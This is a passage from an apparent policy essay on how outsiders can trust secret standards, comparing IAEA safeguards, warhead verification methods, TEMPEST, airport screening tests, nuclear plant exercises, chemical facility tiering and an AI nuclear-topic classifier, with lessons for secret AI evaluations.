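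The IAEA's model agreement also forbids the agency to publish what it learns or pass it to other states. The agency may give its 35-country Board of Governors only as much specific information as necessary. Publishing even a summary of the nuclear material in a country requires the consent of the states concerned.

The agency also keeps its plan for checking each country internal. It used to apply one set of criteria to every plant of a given type, but it now tailors its checks to each state's nuclear industry and record of cooperation. This probably puts inspectors' time where it is most useful, but the agency now has more difficulty showing that it treats countries alike. In the early 2010s, Russia and several other states objected that the new approach left too much to the agency's judgement.

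If design documents are too sensitive for the agency to take away, a state can ask inspectors to read them on its own premises. If one step of a process is a trade secret, the state can ask the agency to set up a special accounting area around it. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out, and if the two agree, they don't need to know what happens inside.

Uranium enrichment plants raise the same problem, because the design of their centrifuges could help another country build a bomb. Under what the IAEA calls limited frequency unannounced access, inspectors can enter the centrifuge hall at short notice. They look around, take samples and check that the plant isn't enriching uranium above the level it declared. The procedure protects the technical details.

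Inspectors can also require operators to submit records before learning what the inspectors will check. At some fuel factories, the operator frequently sends records of its stock and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors then arrive on a random date, at short notice, and compare what they find with the latest records, which the operator can no longer adjust to suit the visit.

### Objecting to an inspector

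Before the IAEA sends an inspector to a country, it has to tell the government the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to accept or refuse, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. The model agreement doesn't require it to give a reason. If the government objects, the IAEA has to propose someone else, and if repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

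A state could use this power to exclude everyone from a hostile country, or everyone who knows a lot about centrifuges. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors who, according to the IAEA, made up about a third of its core group there. Experienced inspectors are hard to replace, and the IAEA (2025) listed the decision among the ways Iran had obstructed verification.

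A state's power to reject inspectors weakens the third of the five checks, on whether reviewers are competent and independent. A company usually chooses its auditor, but a state can't appoint its own inspectors, and whoever replaces a rejected inspector still works for the IAEA. So the most direct damage is to competence, because the replacement won't know the plants as well. Independence can suffer too, if inspectors learn that asking awkward questions gets people removed. Outsiders can at least discover the problem when the agency complains, as it did about Iran.

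### Iraq

The IAEA's worst failure, which came to light in 1991, was missing Iraq's secret attempt to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq had signed a full safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its declared nuclear material about twice a year and found it in order. Part of the secret work took place in other buildings at the research centre where that material was kept. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991, a team photographed trucks taking away large electromagnets for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

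Iraq's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered all of its nuclear material, but the agency mainly checked what Iraq had declared. Regular inspectors could have accounted for all the declared material correctly and still missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme. According to the IAEA, the discovery of that programme and later events in North Korea showed that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities.

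In May 1997 the Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their agreements. It requires them to declare much more, including research without nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site and exports of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect dust, in which a laboratory may find particles of enriched uranium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A state can ask for "managed access" to protect its secrets, but not if this would prevent the work inspectors need to do to give credible assurance.

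The protocol didn't close one large gap in the model agreement. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine. It has to tell the agency how much it has withdrawn, but the agency isn't entitled to classified knowledge of the activity. No country without nuclear weapons has yet run a nuclear submarine under this clause. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency is still consulting the states that plan to.

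### The public conclusion

Each year the IAEA publishes a short conclusion about each country in its Safeguards Statement. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. For another 92, it could conclude only that *declared* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. The distinction matters because Iraq had hidden nuclear work from inspectors while under safeguards. The Additional Protocol was in force in 61 of these 92 states, but the agency was still looking into whether they had anything undeclared. The other 31 had no protocol in force.

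Even the stronger conclusion is less certain than its positive wording suggests. The IAEA states it the way an accountant gives reasonable assurance, but for undeclared activities it depends on the agency having found no sign of any. Absolute assurance is impossible, according to the glossary.

The evidence goes into a longer document, the Safeguards Implementation Report, which the IAEA doesn't normally publish. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) is marked for official use only, but outsiders can read it because a blog posted a copy.

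Sometimes the agency can't reach a conclusion. In 2024, this was true for 15 of the 190 states it inspected, because they still used an outdated agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. Iran is a more serious case. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran refused to let inspectors into them, and the agency stopped all field verification in the country in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which would be about ten significant quantities if all of it was at that level. The agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, said in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) that inspectors would first want to see whether their seals were intact and whether anything was missing.

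In June 2026, the IAEA's Board resolved that the agency couldn't verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons. It released the resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the same day. In September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but with Russia and China opposed, the council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador argued that damage to the bombed sites made safe access impossible. By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant that Iran had declared but not let it inspect, according to a confidential report seen by Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while Iran was under threat of attack,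 according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

The legal obligation to accept inspection is not enough if the state stops cooperating. Inspectors can't conclude that Iran is building a bomb just because it denies them access, but they can report publicly that they no longer know where the uranium is.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

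In their arms treaties, the United States and Russia have mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. A treaty to dismantle warheads would need inspectors to confirm that the object entering the workshop is a real warhead and not an empty casing. They can't open it because the country that owns it, called the host, wants to protect the design, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build such weapons. Even detailed measurements of its radiation could reveal how much plutonium is inside and how it is arranged.

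One approach is to measure a few agreed attributes. The Trilateral Initiative, run by the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002, studied how inspectors could verify surplus weapon material this way. A Russian laboratory later built a prototype that tested whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kg, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons. These criteria can be public because 2 kg is a round figure that doesn't disclose the mass in any particular warhead.

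The detectors work behind an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows only a permitted result, in this case a green or red light for each attribute. The three parties finished most of the technical and legal work, but the governments never put the scheme into practice.

An attribute test is easy to understand but fairly easy to satisfy. A 3 kg lump of weapons plutonium would pass, even though it isn't a warhead. In the other approach, called a template, the equipment records the radiation pattern of a warhead known to be genuine and compares later objects with it. This is much harder to fool, because a dummy has to match the whole pattern. But the pattern is secret, so the inspector now sees neither the standard nor the measurement.

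A template is useful only if it came from a real warhead. If the host supplied a dummy as the reference, a hundred identical dummies would match it. The usual proposal is for inspectors to choose a missile at random from those ready for use and have the host remove a warhead in their presence, because a country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to have put dummies on them. Both sides then seal the warhead, or the template made from it, and keep watch on it until the comparison. Inspectors could also take several warheads of the same type from different missiles and check that they match one another. These steps give inspectors a reason to trust a standard they can't examine, though they don't prove that it is genuine.

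### Who trusts the box?

Both sides have to trust the information barrier. The host fears that the inspectors have hidden something in it to record the secret measurement, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show a green light whatever it measures. Each side would therefore like to be the last to handle it before the measurement. Afterward, the host won't let the inspectors take the barrier away to examine it, because it may still contain secret data.

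From 2007, Britain and Norway worked together on these problems to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in verification. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they reversed their real roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and Britons the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. The two countries also designed a simple information barrier together, so that neither had to accept a machine designed by the other. They still needed a way to confirm that the machine used in an inspection was the one they had designed, and this remained one of the hardest problems.

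A partial answer is for the host to supply several copies of the measuring machine, say ten. The inspectors pick one at random to use and take away the other nine, which have not measured anything, to examine. If the host has rigged one copy, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors will use it, and otherwise they will find it. If the host has rigged two or more, at least one will be among the nine they examine. The host is protected too, because it can inspect the chosen machine before the measurement and keep it afterwards.

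The argument assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged copy, but they might not if it contained a modern chip with billions of transistors. In a 2019 paper, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed using very old electronics instead, and built a working detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The 6502 is simple enough to examine closely, and whoever made a chip decades ago had no reason to rig it to cheat on a warhead inspection.

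### A measurement that contains no secret

An information barrier collects the secret and then hides it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston wanted a measurement that never recorded the secret. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

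The method sends fast neutrons through the warhead towards a bank of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. The detectors contain tiny droplets suspended in a gel, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble. These detectors work without electronics, and the host can put bubbles in them beforehand.

Suppose a detector behind one part of a genuine warhead would register 2,000 neutrons as bubbles. The host secretly preloads that detector with about 3,000 bubbles. A detector behind a denser part would register only 500, so the host preloads it with about 4,500. The host preloads every other detector in the same way, so a genuine warhead brings them all to about 5,000. The inspector sees about the same count at every detector and cannot reconstruct the design from it.

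If a dummy let 2,300 neutrons register at the first detector, the total would be about 5,300. Random counts averaging 5,000 have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5000}$, or about 71, so an excess of 300 is more than four standard deviations and very unlikely to be chance.

The preload has to be random as well. If it were exactly 3,000 every time, the totals would vary only as much as the 2,000 real counts do, and an inspector who repeated the measurement often enough could work out the secret number from the spread.

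The host might also prepare one set of detectors to suit the reference warhead and another to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. A host who has prepared different sets gets caught about half the time. The chance of surviving $k$ rounds is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k,$$

which is below one in a thousand after ten. But this shows only that the two objects match. The inspectors still need a reference they have reason to trust.

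The method protects secret information only when the object matches the reference. Otherwise, the detectors show where the two differ, so a host that placed a real warhead slightly askew could accidentally reveal some of that information.

The 2014 paper reported computer simulations of an unclassified object made of metal and plastic, in which the method could detect the removal of about half a kilogram of tungsten. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested it with real neutrons and bubble detectors, and could tell whether two patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes were the same. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian tested a different method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They shone a beam of high-energy photons through a stand-in warhead and onto a foil of secret composition, which scrambled the result.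 Their equipment could tell an object containing uranium from a hoax in which lead replaced the uranium. Photons of the right energy also distinguish between isotopes, which is difficult with a simple neutron image.

These experiments show that the physics works on simple objects, but a real warhead is more complicated and emits its own radiation. Neither experiment included a host who was trying to cheat.

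### What carries over to secret standards

A secret standard is more like a warhead template than like the IAEA's published 8 kg figure. An information barrier could in principle test a padlock or an AI model against the secret standard and report only whether it passed. This would help to show that reviewers had applied the standard as written, but not that the standard was good, just as a match with a template doesn't show that the reference warhead is real. Inspectors address that problem by taking the reference from a missile the host depends on. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a secret lock standard if the agency relied on it to protect its own buildings, as the Australian government does. A secret AI benchmark would be more credible if officials also used it to decide which models to allow on their own networks.

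Random selection can be applied more directly. An agency could write ten equivalent sets of secret tests and let an outside examiner with security clearance pick nine at random to inspect, leaving the tenth for the model. An agency that had made one set too easy would have a one-in-ten chance of avoiding detection. Writing nine extra sets for each one used would be expensive, although the agency could use them later if the examiner kept them secret.

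Outsiders could also ask the agency to run its test on things they already understand. Warhead inspectors can put an empty container in front of an information barrier to confirm that the light turns red. An agency could likewise test a few old AI models of known ability and publish whether each one crossed the threshold. It would have to limit the number of tests, because every result reveals something about the threshold. Someone with a finely graded series of models could halve the range of possible thresholds with each test, so ten results would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

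Two features of nuclear safeguards are harder to reproduce. The first is an agreed public goal. States disagree about Iran, but INFCIRC/153 publicly defines the inspectors' task as detecting the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes. Executive Order 14409 does not comparably define what must be shown about a covered AI model.

Every method here also requires the consent of the inspected party. A state has to open the plant, a host has to put the warhead in front of the detectors, and an AI developer has to hand over its model, which it may decline to do under a voluntary scheme. When Iran stopped cooperating, the IAEA reported that it could draw no conclusion, and other governments could act on that. As far as outsiders know, nobody has to announce that an AI developer has refused a review, so outsiders can't tell whether officials never saw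 a model or examined it and said nothing.

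## How have regimes with classified standards shown whether they work?

Several American agencies enforce security standards whose details are classified or restricted, and each publishes different information about the results. Outsiders have learned the most about whether the security works from counts of failed tests, and the most about whether officials apply the standard correctly from admitted mistakes. They have learned little from lists of approved products beyond which products to buy.

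### TEMPEST: a list of products

Electronic equipment gives off weak signals that can reveal the information it is handling. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and for the standards that limit these signals. The limits are secret. GIAC's *An Introduction to TEMPEST*, a short guide from an organisation that certifies security professionals, describes one requirements document, NACSIM 5100A, as classified. The National Security Agency (NSA) later certified products against a laboratory test standard dated 15 December 1992.

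Manufacturers had to show the NSA that their products complied. The agency then published lists of certified equipment, from which government departments and their contractors could choose products for handling classified information. For its Level I list, the NSA also required companies to have suitable manufacturing capability and quality controls. Under NSA's *TEMPEST Level I*, a product stays certified only while it meets the standard. An old NSA catalogue has a chapter on endorsed test services, so the testers weren't secret either.

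A buyer could therefore find out which edition of the standard applied, which laboratories had endorsement and whether a particular model was certified. This information covers much of the first, third and fourth checks. As with Australia's secret lock standard, buyers also had some reason to trust limits they hadn't read, because the government itself relied on them.

But the list includes only products that passed. It would look the same whether manufacturers submitted 20 products and all of them passed, or submitted 200 and 180 failed. It also gives no measurements, so a buyer can't tell whether a product passed easily or barely. The vendors supply the product descriptions, and the NSA takes no responsibility for their accuracy.

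Outsiders also cannot judge the standard by waiting for failures. Unlike a warehouse burglary, eavesdropping on a computer's leaked signals may go unnoticed by the victim. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the limits are strict enough.

### Airport screening: 67 failures in 70 tests

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at American airports. Passengers can look up what they may not carry, but the TSA restricts information about how it screens them and what its equipment has to detect. To find out whether screening works, undercover testers try to carry weapons or simulated explosives through a checkpoint. Some testers work for the TSA, and others work for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), an internal watchdog that is independent of the TSA.

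In June 2015 ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that screeners had failed 67 of the inspector general's 70 tests. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reported that government officials then confirmed the figure to CNN and that the inspector general was still writing the report.

The inspector general never published the figure of 67 in 70. In testimony to a House committee that November, John Roth, who then held the post, said the results were classified as Secret (Roth 2015, *TSA*). He did call them "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent at every airport. He also said his auditors had run the tests at eight airports of different sizes, without any special knowledge or training. CNN had reported "dozens of airports", but Roth's count is more reliable because his office did the work. The figure is therefore unofficial,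 but it has good support, and nothing Roth said contradicts it.

Screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, or about 96%. If the tests had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 88% to 98.5%. The real uncertainty is greater because the tests weren't random and results from the same airport may be similar. The result is still very hard to reconcile with screening that usually works. If screeners had an even chance of stopping each tester, the probability of 67 or more failures in 70 independent tests would be far below one in a trillion.

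Outsiders could understand this result without reading the secret standard, because everyone knows a checkpoint is supposed to find weapons. But they could not tell whether the standard was too weak or the screeners had not followed it.

The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), is a single paragraph that reports vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures and makes eight recommendations, but gives no failure rates. Those again came from leaks, which were less precise this time. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said that a guess of 80% was "in the ballpark". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution relayed a CBS News report that the rate was more than 70%.

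These two accounts are compatible, and screening may have improved since 2015. But outsiders can't tell from the lower failure rate, because they don't know how many tests the inspector general ran in 2017 or whether those tests were as difficult as the earlier ones.

An inspector general can describe a trend without revealing the rates. Roth testified that in 2014 his office had found no improvement in checked baggage screening since 2009, despite an investment of more than $550 million. His statement was arguably more informative than the 2017 summary because it compared two results and stated the cost. The next public report on checked baggage, DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), made three recommendations but gave no figures. According to Roth's *Frustrated Travelers* (2016), there were eight audits of passenger and baggage screening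 between 2004 and mid-2016, so officials could have published whether each result was better or worse than the last.

The TSA's own tests are less reliable. *Aviation Security* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is the public version of a classified report. GAO compared the detection rates airport staff and headquarters staff recorded on the same tests, using about 12,000 tests from the 2017 financial year and 3,600 from the first half of the 2018 financial year. It concluded that the TSA office in charge could not ensure the quality of the results. A second TSA office had a sounder process. The public version omits the detection rates, but it gives readers reason to be careful if the TSA later quotes a good rate from its airport tests.

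GAO also reported that since 2015 the second office had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new TSA process for fixing them, and that the process had formally resolved none by September 2018. The TSA might have dealt with some informally. The figure is still useful to publish because it doesn't help attackers and it shows whether anyone is acting on the test results.

Outsiders know even less about the latest round. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, issued a final report on 1 November 2025, but DHS had restricted a key finding to 13 people, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The 13 included three members of Congress but nobody from the TSA's leadership. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, testified that the department had implemented all the recommendations. Cuffari wrote to the TSA on 4 March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this and that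 the recommendations remained unresolved.

The restriction kept a test result from the agency that had to act on it. The public learned about the problem from correspondence between officials, and CBS News did not report a failure rate.

### Nuclear plants: an annual count

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants to be able to defend against a hypothetical attack, called the design-basis threat, which specifies the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics. The public can read a general description, but the NRC restricts the details. Plant operators know the details because they have to plan a defence. Two factories that handle highly enriched uranium must meet a similar standard and also guard against theft.

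The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how the agency tests each site, normally once every three years. Inspectors study the site's defences and rehearse possible attacks on a model of it. They then design scenarios with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. In the exercise, a mock attacking force tries to reach the plant's safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or spent fuel pool. One group of guards responds with simulated weapons while the normal guard force keeps protecting the plant.

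By law the NRC has to report the results to Congress every year in two versions, one classified and one not. In 2025 it carried out 18 of these inspections, with 33 exercises:

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The site showed that its defence works as planned | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers simulated destroying some of a set of vital equipment, but not all of it | 1 |
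| Ineffective | The site did not show that its defence works as planned | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise, so nobody could judge the outcome | 0 |

The report also gives the number of ineffective exercises in each year since 2018. There were eight in total and never more than two in a year. These figures are much better evidence than a leak because they are official, they cover every exercise, and the NRC defines each result.

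The report is detailed enough that outsiders can also find things in it to question. The NRC classed all eight ineffective exercises as "Green" findings, meaning very low security significance. There may be good reasons for this, such as operators quickly correcting the problems, but the label is odd for an exercise in which a site failed to show that its defence worked. The details are in an enclosure that the public can't see.

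The total number of security findings fell by 48% between 2024 and 2025, to 64. The NRC completed 10% fewer inspections, partly because of a government shutdown, and from June 2025 it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples. It attributes some of the fall to changes in how it inspects. Security may have improved too, but the drop alone doesn't prove it.

The 91% success rate for nuclear plants and the 4% rate for airport checkpoints can't be compared directly as measures of protection, because checkpoint staff don't know that a test is happening, whereas a plant knows in advance because it has to provide a second guard force. The nuclear result also depends on the strength of the mock attackers, which is secret. A high success rate would mean little if the design-basis threat were unrealistically weak.

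In 2006, GAO found that NRC staff had consulted the nuclear industry on a draft of a new design-basis threat and then removed or changed some of the proposals. GAO said this created the appearance that the agency had considered what plants could reasonably defend against, and not only what terrorists might do. GAO did not show that the final standard was too weak, and counts of successful exercises can't settle whether it was.

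The published figures may soon become harder to interpret. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to observe one exercise run by the operator instead of running two of its own. The agency wants operators to find their own weaknesses, and they may do that well. But operators would plan the tests they have to pass, and there would be about half as many. If the number of ineffective exercises fell to zero in 2029, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the guards had improved or the tests had become easier.

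### Chemical plants: an error that officials admitted

In 2007 DHS began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme to protect chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. It combined a public trigger with a secret assessment, much as De Mooy suggests for AI. The rule listed 322 chemicals and a threshold quantity for each. Any facility that held at least that much, such as 10,000 pounds of butane, had to send information to DHS. Officials then used a restricted method to decide whether the facility was high-risk and, if so, to place it in one of four tiers, with tier 1 for the highest risk. Companies learned their tier but not the full calculation behind it.

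About 40,000 facilities submitted information. By January 2013, DHS had designated about 4,400 of them high-risk and given about 3,500 a final tier, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013).

DHS put some facilities in the wrong tier. In February 2011 the contracting officials responsible for running one of the models told DHS managers that it contained incorrect data about the release of certain chemicals. In June 2011 DHS corrected the model and moved about 250 facilities to a lower tier. It later removed about 100 of those from the programme. The error had overstated the danger, so it probably mainly harmed companies that had planned or bought security they didn't need.

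The error seems to have affected a large share of the facilities that the faulty model had ranked. The model covered only the risk of release, and in January 2013 the risks of release and sabotage together accounted for only about 10% of final tiers, or some 350 facilities. The 250 facilities are therefore better compared with 350 than with the full 3,500. The comparison is rough because the totals come from different dates and DHS could tier one facility for several risks.

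In September 2012, DHS officials told GAO they were confident that the correction had made the model more accurate. The next month they reported a second defect. The model had left out population density for about 150 facilities outside the continental United States. After further examination, they expected the defect to affect only two facilities and to change neither one's tier. Although minor, the defect shows that officials can sincerely vouch for a secret method without knowing that part of it is defective.

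An individual company could hardly have found either error, since it saw only its own result. Chemical Facility Security News (2013), a trade blog, reports that a Dow Chemical executive, speaking also for the industry's trade association, told Congress in March 2013 that some members had questioned their tiers because they didn't match the companies' own security assessments. The complaint was sensible, but a mismatch doesn't show which assessment is wrong.

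GAO could say more because it had access to the method and compared it with published documents. The department's rule required it to consider the consequences of an attack, the threat and the facility's vulnerability. GAO found that the method left out economic damage, considered threat for only about a tenth of the facilities and treated all facilities as equally vulnerable. Outsiders could follow this criticism without seeing the formula because the public rule listed what the formula had to take into account.

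DHS accepted GAO's recommendations. By 2018 it had revised the method to address them and most of the findings of a separate expert review, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). It had also started checking the information facilities reported about themselves.

The new method changed many facilities' results. Chemical Facility Security News (2017) reported on a 2017 DHS presentation about a sample of 8,000 new submissions, in which 51% moved between tiers, 35% stayed where they were, 5% entered the tiers and 5% left them. The percentages probably don't refer to all 8,000, because that would mean that more than 7,000 facilities had already been in a tier, far more than the programme covered in 2013. The changes don't show that all the old tiers were mistakes, since a method that counts more kinds of risk should produce a different ranking. But companies that had relied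 on their old tier as a measure of risk had reason to reconsider.

Being in a tier also didn't mean a facility was secure. By December 2012 DHS had carried out only 56 of the inspections it required before approving a security plan. GAO estimated DHS would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans in its queue. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023.

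### A nuclear classifier for an AI model

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It has worked with Anthropic since April 2024 to find out whether the company's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A company would struggle to test this alone because the people who know which answers are dangerous can't tell it everything they know.

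In August 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about topics such as energy or medicine. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement that day. NNSA staff had spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that they could share it with the company's staff, and Anthropic built the classifier from it. The list is not public, and Anthropic has not seen all the classified knowledge behind it.

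To test the classifier without using customers' conversations, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

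These three figures reveal something about the test. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

$$0.948h + (1-h) = 0.962,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.73$. In a test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

Because harmful conversations are rare in real use, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose there are 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 100 harmful ones, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 1,000 false alarms and catch about 95 of the harmful conversations, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The classifier might do much better than this, but the published test was too small to show it.

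After Anthropic began monitoring a share of real traffic, its classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, so this was a small covert test. Anthropic did not report the number of those prompts, how many real conversations the classifier flagged, or how many of those flags were correct.

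The classifier does better on the third check than most company claims, since the NNSA has expertise that Anthropic lacks and has no product to sell. It does less well on the first, because Anthropic repeatedly refined the classifier after feedback and did not report whether the final figures came from prompts it had not already used. The figures come from a preliminary test, and neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have published newer ones.

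### Which output told outsiders most?

The table sets out how far the public evidence goes on each of the five checks.

| Regime | Fixed beforehand? | Applied as written? | Competent, independent reviewers? | Thing in use? | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST | Yes, a dated edition | Only the NSA's word | NSA, with endorsed laboratories | Yes, while certification lasts | No public evidence |
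| Airport screening | Unknown | Doubts about some of the TSA's own tests | Inspector general, independent of the TSA | Yes, working checkpoints | Unclear: failures may lie in the standard or its use |
| Nuclear plants | Probably, as a standing requirement | Only the NRC's word | NRC, but operators will run exercises after 2028 | Yes, though guards expect the exercise | Questioned by GAO in 2006 |
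| Chemical plants | Yes, with later revisions | No, for about 250 facilities | DHS, later examined by GAO and outside experts | Relied on facilities' own reports | Gaps in 2013, which DHS later addressed |
| Nuclear classifier | No, it developed alongside the tests | NNSA confirmed the labels | Anthropic, with NNSA checks | Partly: real conversations were more varied | Unknown |

A published result is informative if it would probably have looked different under a failing regime. A list of certified products is weak evidence because the NSA, for example, could have published much the same list of TEMPEST products whether its limits were strict or lax.

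The airport failure rate, though leaked, is the strongest evidence here because a working system would almost never have produced it. If auditors with no special training can usually get through a checkpoint, it has a serious problem whatever the standard requires. A low failure rate is less informative when the test is secret, because an easy test also produces few failures. If elite attackers with an undisclosed brief usually fail to get into a nuclear plant, outsiders need to know more about the brief before they can judge the plant's security.

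The NRC's report is the best of the five models for regular publication. It gives the number of failures and the number of tests, defines its terms, and comes out every year, so officials can't publish results only from good years. It would be even more convincing if a body outside the NRC occasionally ran the exercises, as the inspector general does at airports.

Summary reports without numbers are considerably less informative. The inspector general's 2017 paragraph showed the public that a problem existed, which a list of certified products cannot do. But it would have read almost the same whether screeners had failed 20% or 80% of the tests.

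The chemical case is the only one in which outsiders know that officials misapplied a secret method, roughly how often, and when they corrected it. They know this because DHS admitted the error, and the admission is easy to believe because DHS had no reason to invent a mistake that embarrassed it. But such admissions are rare and may come years late. An agency that never admits an error may be careful, or it may not have looked for errors.

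*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares seven American security regimes, including the nuclear and chemical ones. One of its options for AI is for the government to place developers in tiers by risk, try to break into their systems and publicly disclose failures to comply. This would test how well developers protect their models from theft, not what the models can do. But outsiders would learn about failures as well as successes, which they currently don't from the government's review of frontier models.

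## Who can examine the secret criteria on outsiders' behalf?

Undercover tests can show that a checkpoint misses weapons, but someone has to read the secret rules to learn what they require and whether officials follow them. Outsiders usually depend on a cleared overseer, a person or body allowed to see secret material and report on it to people without access.

Suppose an overseer reads the secret standard that the Model 7 padlock passed, along with its earlier versions and the laboratory's notes. She questions the testers and writes a report. The agency deletes the passages that could help a burglar, and she publishes the rest. The warehouse owner may learn from it that the laboratory skipped the cold-weather trial, or that she thinks the standard is too weak for a building with few guards. She can help with all five checks, including adequacy. But the owner has to trust that the agency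 showed her everything, that she knows enough about locks, that she is independent of the agency and the maker, and that the deletions didn't change the meaning of her report. He can look up her career and the law that protects her job, but he can't check whether the agency withheld anything from her.

### Watchdogs with clearance

An inspector general works inside a federal department but reports to both its head and Congress. The law gives the inspector access to the department's records, and John Roth used that access to criticise airport screening. But the head of the Pentagon can stop an audit by its inspector general on national security grounds, and must then explain the decision to Congress. The Pentagon includes the NSA, which has a central role in the AI review. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving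 Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

GAO is more independent of the agencies it examines because it works for Congress and its head serves a single 15-year term. However, it has less access to intelligence agencies. Under a 2011 directive, those agencies generally don't give GAO information for reviews of their core intelligence work, such as collection and analysis. It is unclear whether a test of AI models counts as core intelligence work.

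Members of Congress can see secrets without a security clearance, but they can't freely repeat them. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He couldn't reveal the interpretation, so the public could not judge whether his objection was right. Two years later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that officials had used a power to demand records "relevant" to an investigation to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The Senate has a procedure for publishing secrets over a president's objection, but has apparently never used it.

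The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, then examined the collection of phone records and published a detailed report in January 2014. A majority of its members concluded that the programme had no sound legal basis, and the report found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Publishing such findings is about as much as a cleared overseer can do for the public, although the leak had made the board's task easier by revealing that the programme existed.

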